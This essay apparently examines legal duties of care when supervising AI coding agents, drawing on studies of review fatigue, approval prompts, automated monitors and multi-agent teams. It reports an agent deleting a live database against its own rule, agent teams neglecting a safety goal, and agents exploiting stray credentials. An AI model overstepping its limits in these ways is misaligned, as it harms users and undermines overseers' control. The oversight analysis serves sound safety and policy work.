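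Now suppose the agent works on a system where an accident would cost $500 million, and everything else stays the same. Without precautions, the expected loss is $10 million. Restricted credentials and backups reduce it to $1 million, and requiring approval for irreversible actions reduces it to $500,000. Reading every change would then reduce the expected loss by another $250,000 and cost $150,000, so due care requires it. On these figures, reading every change is worthwhile when an accident would cost more than $300 million.

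This is why one rule about how much of an agent's work to read would not suit every company. A claimant also does not have to argue that the company should have read everything. If one change in 500 affects code that can delete records, reading only those changes would cost about $300. If that achieved most of the $500 saving, due care would require it even in the smaller case.

The arithmetic depends on numbers that companies rarely have. A year without an accident does not show whether the yearly chance is 2 percent or 20 percent. In this example, 20 percent would give the same three answers as 2 percent. But if the chance were 0.2 percent, restricted credentials and backups would save $1,800, less than the $5,000 they cost. The effect of human review is just as uncertain, because people who check routine work tend to stop paying attention.

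The loss in the formula, *L*, should include harm to other people as well as the company's own costs, though a company can easily count only its own. PocketOS's customers and the people waiting for their cars all lost something, even if some of them could not have claimed compensation.

The formula also ignores whether a company could pay for the damage. A 0.004 percent chance of losing $500 million has the same expected cost as a 2 percent chance of losing $1 million, but the company could probably pay for only the smaller loss. Nor does the formula give special weight to injury or death. Abungu cites the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who argues that people should avoid causing physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even when that costs more than the expected damages. Many people would agree that a company shouldn't expose its neighbours to a serious danger merely because preventing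 it would cost slightly more.

### How jurors judge people who work with AI

Most juries decide whether a reasonable person would have done what the defendant did, without calculating expected losses. Researchers have tested how AI affects these judgements, mainly with cases about doctors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each person read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every scenario the physician's decision harmed the patient, and participants judged whether the physician was liable.

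Physicians who accepted the system's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to give nonstandard care and giving standard care instead. The second finding is a little surprising because legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would increase a physician's liability.

According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the American evidence shows that lay jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject AI recommendations. The paper also notes that in some legal systems court-appointed experts decide liability instead.

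The closest parallel in engineering to a doctor rejecting AI advice is an engineer overriding a second agent that reviews the first one's work. If the reviewing agent warned that a change could stop the pumps and the engineer released the change anyway, the logs would show the warning, and jurors who blame doctors for rejecting AI advice might well blame the engineer too. Selbst describes a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. It gives so many warnings that doctors start to ignore them, and it records each one they ignore. An engineer who overrode a warning would want evidence of how many earlier warnings were false.

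*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors could be liable for following flawed AI advice and, once a tool becomes part of standard care, for ignoring it. An engineer could similarly be liable for refusing to use an agent that finds faults better than people do.

The experiment by Tobia and colleagues is a limited guide to how jurors would judge an engineer who delegates work to an agent. Participants judged written scenarios without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Medicine also has standard treatments, whereas engineers have not settled on a standard way to supervise an agent. Above all, the doctors in the scenarios made the final decision themselves. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight does not accept or reject each action, so jurors would have to judge the decision to leave it unsupervised,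 which the experiment did not test.

### When a careful user still causes harm

Even a company that takes every worthwhile precaution will sometimes cause harm. In the earlier example, restricted credentials, backups and approvals leave an expected loss of $1,000 a year. Negligence law leaves that loss with the people who suffer it, whereas strict liability would make the company pay. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

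The case for strict liability is much the same as the case for making employers pay for their employees' mistakes. Strict liability would give the company no reason to take less care. The company would still buy the two precautions that save more than they cost, and still wouldn't spend $150,000 to save $500. Strict liability would also spare the victim the expense of proving what a careful engineer would have done, and such proof may be impossible in the kind of case that worries Selbst.

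Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability, focusing mainly on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. A developer usually receives only part of the benefit its model creates, and the rest goes to users and the public. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold features that do more good than harm. For example, a developer that was liable whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine might make its model refuse to discuss doses at all. Negligence law avoids this by making liability depend on whether providing the information was justified.

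Ramakrishnan argues that if developers are strictly liable for harm, a general government subsidy for useful AI would not help, because a developer would still save money by refusing each risky request. A subsidy for each useful answer might work, but no government could easily administer one.

A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to models with abnormally dangerous abilities, as American law does for activities such as blasting. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could tell which models qualify. A model that can find software flaws may help an attacker exploit them or help the owner fix them. Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and powerful models are spreading quickly.

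These objections are weaker when a company uses an agent on its own systems. The company knows what the agent is for and gets much of the benefit through lower costs. If the agent floods somebody's house, it does not seem unreasonable to treat the damage as one of the costs of using it. But strict liability that applied only to agents' errors, like treating agents as employees, would favour conventional software and could push companies towards older programs that fail more often.

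Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law to help claimants. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer from this alone that the developer had been careless. Under a stronger version of this rule, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Developers would also have a duty to avoid causing certain purely financial losses, such as when a malfunctioning sales agent defrauds a customer.

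The inference is strongest against developers, because they trained the model and hold the evidence about how they tested it. It is much weaker against a practitioner, because an agent can behave outrageously despite good supervision. A claimant would still need to identify something the practitioner did badly, such as giving the agent an access token it did not need. If both the practitioner and the agent's developer were careful, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim, and only strict liability or insurance would shift it.

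## How well people supervise AI agents in practice

The ACM and IEEE codes, licensing boards and courts rely on a person to catch an agent's mistakes, either by reviewing its work or by approving its actions in advance. That person has to stay alert through a lot of routine, mostly correct output. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at this, and researchers have now measured how well they do it with AI agents.

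### Fading attention and misplaced trust

People who monitor something for a long time notice less and less, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and had to report the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

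Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and it affects even people who are alert. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students monitored instruments in a flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students watching the same instruments without the aid.

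In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) cites similar findings from aviation. Pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and people cope badly when they suddenly have to take over in an emergency.

Experienced software developers can also fail to check AI work carefully. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, one experienced developer gave up on a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary.

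### Approving actions one at a time

Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

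Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic built to replace most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers would have added little to it. According to the published counts, they refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 percent. If testers had refused those 116 commands as often as they refused dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

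Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and someone guarding a live database would probably do better than 13.6 percent. But figures from real use are not very reassuring. Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent sometimes presents for approval before it starts work. This comparison is more telling because users who reject a plan have at least read it, though they may often reject it because they dislike the approach and not because it is dangerous.

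A prompt about a single command is also harder to judge than a plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs may not be in the action. At PocketOS, a prompt showing the deletion request would have helped only someone who knew what the volume held. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show users what they were approving. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

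Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habits in themselves. They said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust.

Experienced users tend to stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

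That interpretation is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting only partly support it. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Both show that someone was paying attention, but not that they would have caught a dangerous action. Interrupting also can't prevent harm that takes nine seconds. People supervised complex work less, with some involvement in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones.

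### A company that doubled its output

Reviewing finished code avoids the constant interruptions, but the amount of code can overwhelm reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

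The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 because there were also more developers. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
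|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate how much work reviewers did. For every 100 pull requests before the target there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no human reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers did not give AI's code less scrutiny than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, they found that those written by AI received about 9 percent more human comments.

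The thinner review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers' own rate of reversals did not rise after they adopted AI. One could fairly argue that the missing reviews had not been catching much. He and colleagues are more cautious, because reversals do not capture undiscovered defects, accidents in use, or code that is becoming harder to maintain. Reversals may also fall because a company that examines its code less finds fewer of the problems that would prompt them.

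The reversal rate is an even weaker guide to negligence. A single deleted database among nearly 200,000 changes would not noticeably change the rate, yet that is the kind of accident that leads to lawsuits. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had generous AI budgets and many new codebases, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) worry that developers who only skim changes never learn how the code works, and so become less able to review it later. This is their opinion, not a measured effect, but Elish reports something similar in pilots, whose skills fade when automation does most of the flying.

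### Letting agents check one another

The company in that study filled much of the gap with AI reviewers. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in a team look after safety as well as one agent working alone, and whether having them review each other's work helps.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals. Catching 95 percent of the 28 sepsis cases in the 100-patient test group meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 patients cost only the minimum of $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents, which had information that a missed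 case was fatal, therefore had to decide how many cases to miss.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, which involved a program that recommended news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, 3 points. A company therefore cannot assume that a model will be safe in a team just because it was safe alone or in a team on a different task.

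Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams stuck to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on patient data, to notice that it was missing cases, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, a single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points, but only 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

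Several obvious remedies were unreliable:

- having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems;
- giving the team a group chat, which helped only some models;
- telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system;
- requiring agents to report safety concerns to the manager.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and also to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. With every model, this brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent on the sepsis task.

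The experiment used only Claude models, and its tasks deliberately set safety against cost, so it does not show how often an AI reviewer misses an ordinary bug. In Sion and April's experiment, a separate testing agent caught more faults than the agent that wrote the code, but the testing agent had one clearly defined job, much like a safety lead. Telling every agent that it is responsible seems to work about as badly as it often does with people.

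AI reviews do not necessarily make human reviewers better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, the supervisor is usually the easiest person to blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

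One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft they mainly monitored. Elish does not deny that the pilots made a fatal error, but she objects that they took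 nearly all the blame even though designers and managers shared control of the flight.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish chose her cases to explain how people can blame the wrong party, so they do not show how often this happens. She was also writing about public opinion, not legal liability. A court has more time and better evidence than a newspaper, but an employer deciding quickly whom to dismiss may not.

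For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who used AI systems at work. The six doctors could overrule the AI, but the five bank employees mostly could not. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the employees had to explain its decisions to customers, a role the researchers call "explainer-of-record". One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved for a loan and the other refused. He could only say that he was sorry. Two branch managers had seen bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters, but the system gave them little way to take those causes into account.

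Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker answers for a decision that the system made. A developer using an agent has more authority than the bank employees, since they can usually reject the result. But that authority can shrink in practice. A recruiting director in the study said that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A developer whose employer wants twice as many pull requests might feel the same about sending one back. The comparison is only suggestive, because the sample was small and none of the 16 participants worked as a software developer.

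Longer workflows carry a different risk, which a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* calls a "responsibility cascade". According to a summary in SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an agent's workflow. One person might write the task, another approve the plan, an AI reviewer pass the code and a third person release it, with each person assuming that someone else had checked it properly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly argues that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across their owners, users and designers.

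A cascade, which leaves nobody responsible, and a crumple zone, which makes one person responsible for everything, can both happen in the same accident. While the work is going on, everyone relies on everyone else, and afterwards whoever clicked "approve" gets the blame. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the vendors' terms of service it examined also make users responsible for an agent's output, however much the agent did by itself.

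### Whether a duty to review makes sense

These findings support a serious objection to any duty to review everything an agent does, which is that most developers would not do it. They would approve actions without reading them, as the testers did, or approve code without comment, as the reviewers did. If an accident followed, the duty would not have prevented it, but the developer could be blamed because the log would show that they had approved the command that caused it.

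One objection is that the developer should have paid attention. Courts do hold people to standards that many fail to meet, and a tired lorry driver cannot excuse a crash by showing that drivers often get tired. But we expect the driver to stop rather than stay alert for 20 hours, and we expect the employer to set a schedule that allows it, so the comparison supports the objection less than it might seem to.

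A company can also exercise care by limiting what an agent may do. If it knows that people refuse few dangerous commands after the fiftieth prompt, it is hardly being careful when its only safeguard is the two-hundredth. It could instead run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent cannot reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84 percent. After reading about the test of auto mode, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but noted that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He resolved to find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

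Fewer approval prompts also make careful review possible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. If only those needed approval, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need it for about eight, few enough for a person to consider each one properly. The figure is an average across many customers, and Claude classified the actions, so a particular company's share could be much higher.

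Limits also have weaknesses. A sandbox protects only what its owner remembered to put outside it, as the stray token at PocketOS showed. A permission that was sensible when granted may not suit what the agent does later, a problem that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also raises. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

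For tasks that nobody can confine or watch closely enough, the careful choice may be not to delegate. Anthropic showed how badly people review commands, yet it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system well. A developer who would have to approve dozens of them a day, on a system they did not understand, should not give the job to an agent on those terms. Refusing to delegate also carries risk, because people make mistakes when they move a database by hand, and an agent may make fewer.

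Both parts of the reply depend on whether the responsible person has the authority to act. The developer who reviews the code often did not choose the agent, create its credentials or set the output target, and may not be free to refuse to use the agent. North Carolina's rule on responsible charge requires that authority, and the safety lead in Srinivasan's experiment had it too. If the person named as responsible lacks it, naming them mostly decides in advance who will be blamed.

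## What a reasonable practitioner would do when supervising an agent

Neither the professional codes nor the courts have yet set out a complete standard for supervising AI agents. But the codes, licence rules, tool standards and negligence cases overlap enough to suggest what one would contain. A reasonable practitioner would:

1. judge whether the task is fit to delegate to an agent;
2. be competent to judge the result;
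3. specify the goal and the limits;
4. restrict the agent's access and authority to what the task needs;
5. require approval before irreversible actions;
6. verify the work by a method independent of the agent, in proportion to the harm possible;
7. keep records, and be able to stop the agent and recover.

This list is a reconstruction, not settled law. A court could drop some of these duties, add others or leave the whole question to a jury. Each party's duties also depend on what it controls. In a large company, the duty to restrict access falls mostly on the deployer because it creates the credentials, whereas a freelancer working alone owes all seven duties.

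### Choosing the task and the supervisor

Before starting an agent, a careful practitioner asks what it could damage, whether anyone could undo the damage, and whether a person could realistically check the work. Principle 2.6 of the ACM Code supports this practice, since it makes professionals responsible for judging whether an assignment is feasible and advisable. Negligence law also holds people responsible for choosing an unsuitable contractor, but that rule is about people and applies to software only by analogy.

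The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, an automation company, decided which internal IT requests an agent could handle. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and whether human review was feasible. The agent now handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and releases to live systems. The case study gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell whether Dayos gave the agent the right amount of autonomy for each type of request. A practitioner who never considers how much autonomy to give an agent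 falls short of the duty of care.

The duty to be competent has the strongest support of the seven. The ACM and IEEE codes both limit practitioners to work they are competent to do, and the Texas and North Carolina licensing boards tell engineers not to use AI to go beyond their competence. A supervisor must be able to recognise a dangerous step and explain why the result is acceptable, but need not be as fast or as accurate as the agent. IMDA warns that people who "vibe code", building software by describing it to an AI, may lack the expertise to review the code it writes.

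Supervisors also need to know how the agent fails. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that a company is careless if it trains people only on a system that is working normally. There is less support for holding amateurs to a duty of competence, since someone who builds an app as a hobby may owe only ordinary care.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Good instructions name the systems that are out of bounds and tell the agent to stop and ask if it gets stuck. An instruction like "Fix the login fault" does neither. The Software Engineering Code requires achievable goals and well-documented specifications (clauses 3.02 and 3.08), but those clauses are about the software, not about instructions to whoever writes it. NSPE's comparison of AI with an engineering intern is more relevant here, because an engineer sets an intern's guidelines and constraints.

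An agent can ignore instructions or lose track of them, so IMDA recommends controls that the agent cannot override. For example, if an agent must not use a certain tool, the company should tell the agent not to use it and also block it.

The codes do not mention restricting an agent's access, but negligence law gives good reason to do it. The burden of issuing a narrow credential is usually far smaller than the loss it could prevent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends credentials that expire when the job is done. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

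*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to assume that advanced agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A practitioner should therefore expect an agent to find a password left in a file it can read. Before the agent starts work, the practitioner can test its restrictions by attempting a forbidden action. Running the agent under a developer's own account falls short of reasonable care if that account can delete live data.

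The closest support for requiring approval of irreversible actions is the rule on responsible charge, which gives an engineer authority to reject work before anyone builds it. No such rule binds most software developers. The duty to require approval is also one of the weaker ones, because there is evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing. It is worth keeping only if approvals are rare and the reviewer can understand what they are approving. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects.

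The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that people, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent that mistook a volume for a test volume could also decide that deleting it needed no approval. The approval must also be impossible to skip. *Agentic AI* (2026), a brief from GMU CARE, a research centre at George Mason University, does not count a step that can be bypassed as a check.

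Making an action reversible is often better than asking the practitioner to approve it. If every deletion waits 48 hours before taking effect, the practitioner has two days to notice a mistake instead of a few seconds.

### Checking the work and recovering from mistakes

The Software Engineering Code requires a well-founded belief that software is safe, North Carolina's board requires engineers to be able to reproduce results without AI, and DO-178C requires engineers to verify the output of tools they have not qualified. All three suggest checking the agent's work in a way that does not depend on the agent. The Hyatt Regency judgment adds that care should increase with the potential for harm.

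A practitioner can check a change to a website's colours at a glance, but needs to run software for a sewage pumping station on a simulator with a blocked sensor. An agent's report that its tests passed is not an independent check, and neither are tests that it could edit. The agent's displayed reasoning is little better because, as IMDA points out, it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. There is little guidance on how much checking is enough for ordinary commercial software. The most detailed rules cover aircraft, cars and sealed designs, and elsewhere a jury would have to decide what was reasonable.

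The ACM Code obliges people who cause harm to undo or reduce it as far as possible, which is difficult without a backup or a way to stop the agent. North Carolina's engineers must keep records to prove they were in responsible charge. Most unlicensed developers have no general duty to keep such records, although not having them would make it harder to defend a lawsuit.

A practitioner meets this duty by having a log that the agent cannot alter, a tested way to cut off its access, and a backup that somebody has successfully restored. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and suggest recording near-misses, in which an agent did no harm but easily could have. If the system blocks an agent from running a forbidden command, the practitioner should find out why the agent tried it before restarting the agent.

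### Where published guidance disagrees

Regulators and professional bodies broadly agree that an agent's access should be limited, that humans should be responsible for its work, and that there should be a way to stop it. They disagree about which tasks to delegate and how much a person must check.

| | Tasks an agent may do | What people must check | Whether another AI may check |
|---|---|---|---|
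| CISA and allied agencies | Only low-risk, non-sensitive ones | High-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, in advance | Yes for moderate stakes, but high stakes also need a person |
| Singapore | Those whose remaining risk the organisation can accept | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Yes, alongside human oversight |
| British and Irish accountancy bodies | Complex ones, within limits the accountant sets | Every output | AI must not replace professional judgement |
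| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | High-risk ones, with safeguards | Enough for the risk, autonomy and context | Human oversight is still required |

CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance with Australia and the other allies on 1 May. The guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, which is the most cautious position in the table and is hard to reconcile with its own advice on approving high-stakes actions. The agencies wrote partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where caution makes more sense. For ordinary software companies, Singapore's approach is more realistic. One of its case studies is Terminal 3, a data privacy company that lets an agent run its monthly payroll. Payroll is not low-risk, but the human resources director sets a maximum total payment before each run, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the limits.

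At the other extreme, the accountancy bodies expect every AI output to be checked. CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a consultation draft published in June, calls for "constrained autonomy", makes the accountant responsible for whatever an agent does, and tells accountants never to take an AI output at face value. Checking every output works for a tax calculation but not for an agent that takes thousands of small steps, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. CCAB used AI tools to draft the statement and had specialists check it, but they missed a typo, "beach" for "breach", in a warning that agents must not breach professional principles.

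The EU's AI Act is the only item in the table with the force of law. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against over-reliance, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

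These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They wouldn't apply to most coding agents anyway, because the high-risk label depends mainly on what a system is for. The label could apply to an AI safety component that runs a water supply, but probably not to an agent that helped an engineer write the software.

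Htin objects that such laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can do the job, and so in effect require people to fail. This is a little unfair to article 26, which requires the human to have competence and authority. But the criticism is still partly right, because training does not stop attention from fading.

NIST's work specifically on agents is less advanced. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's standard security controls to different uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. (A September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The only draft listed by late October was an outline on predictive AI. The joint practices on incidents are more concrete, but they are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test advanced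 agents.

An American court could treat voluntary frameworks such as NIST's and Singapore's as evidence of reasonable care, as it could with other standards. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors and government buyers expect. In Singapore, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do even though compliance with the framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

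### The verdict on PocketOS

PocketOS probably fell short on two of the seven duties, restricting access and being able to recover. Giving an agent a routine job in a test environment was reasonable, and nothing in the published accounts suggests the company's staff could not have judged the result. The agent also had a written rule against destructive commands, which it broke.

PocketOS's clearest lapse was relying on backups stored beside the live data. The newest backup it could reach elsewhere was three months old, and a company whose customers need today's bookings should have had a newer one. This backup arrangement would have been careless even if a person had deleted the volume by mistake.

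Leaving the token in a file that the agent could read was probably careless too. Crane created the token to manage web domains and says nothing warned him that it could delete data. That is a good answer to criticism of the token's powers, but it doesn't justify leaving the token where the agent could read it. Even a token limited to domains could have let an agent working on a test system take customers' websites offline.

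It is harder to say who was at fault for the lack of approval. PocketOS was responsible for its choice if it had switched off an approval prompt that would have covered the request. If Cursor offered no such prompt, Cursor was mainly at fault. Either way, Cursor could have used software to block destructive commands instead of relying on the model to obey the rule against them. The case against Anthropic is weaker, because one bad guess by a model does not show that the model was defective.

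Railway's main lapse was the lack of an undo period in its API. Its dashboard had one, so a customer might reasonably have expected the API to have one too. Htin cites the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That principle weighs against Railway, because one change on its part would have protected all its customers. Railway has since made the change, though American courts do not usually let claimants use later repairs to prove earlier carelessness. Railway does deserve credit for its offsite copies, without which PocketOS might have lost three months of data.

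The practitioner who gave the agent its task that afternoon may have done nothing wrong if other people had handled the token and the backups. In a company as small as PocketOS, one person may have done all three jobs.

Most of the official guidance came too late to count against PocketOS. CISA and its allies published theirs a week after the deletion, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens only in September. The first version of Singapore's framework had been out since January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). But the case against PocketOS doesn't depend on any of this guidance, because the advice to protect passwords and keep separate backups is much older than AI agents.

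### An agent more accurate than its supervisor

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 database changes a month, of which 10 are wrong. Its supervisor spots and fixes 6 of the 10, but also rejects 20 of the 990 good ones. If he replaces those 20 with faulty versions of his own, the month ends with 24 errors, compared with 10 if he had approved everything.

Now suppose that a rejection only sends the change back for another test, which settles the matter correctly. The supervisor then prevents 6 errors at the price of 20 unnecessary delays. If *M* is the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a delay, ignoring the supervisor's own time, the check is worthwhile when

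6*M* > 20*R*

or when an error costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a delay. That is very likely for a change that could delete records and unlikely for one that adjusts the wording of a menu. A supervisor who is less accurate than the agent should therefore be able to stop a dangerous change, but should not replace it without testing the alternative.

Selbst's problem arises again when an AI system detects tumours from patterns that no doctor can see. Htin argues that the burden of verifying its output is then practically infinite. But a doctor can often check the diagnosis with a biopsy, without seeing the pattern. The duty to verify is impossible to meet only when no independent test exists. The practitioner then has to decide whether the agent's record justifies relying on it at all.

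Htin also suggests making people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A judge, for example, would write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, and would have to reconcile the two if they differed. This takes time, so it suits a few important decisions better than many routine ones.

### A manager with fifty agents

At the rate in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day needs approval for about eight of them, so fifty such agents need about 400 approvals a day. A manager who spends five minutes on each and sets aside four hours a day can get through 48, enough for six agents. Approving all 400 in that time would leave 36 seconds for each.

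The manager could recruit eight more reviewers, or cut irreversible actions to about one per agent per day by adding undo periods and moving work to disposable copies. If he does neither, he should run fewer agents. A reasonable limit on the number of agents therefore depends more on how many decisions they leave for a person than on how capable they are.

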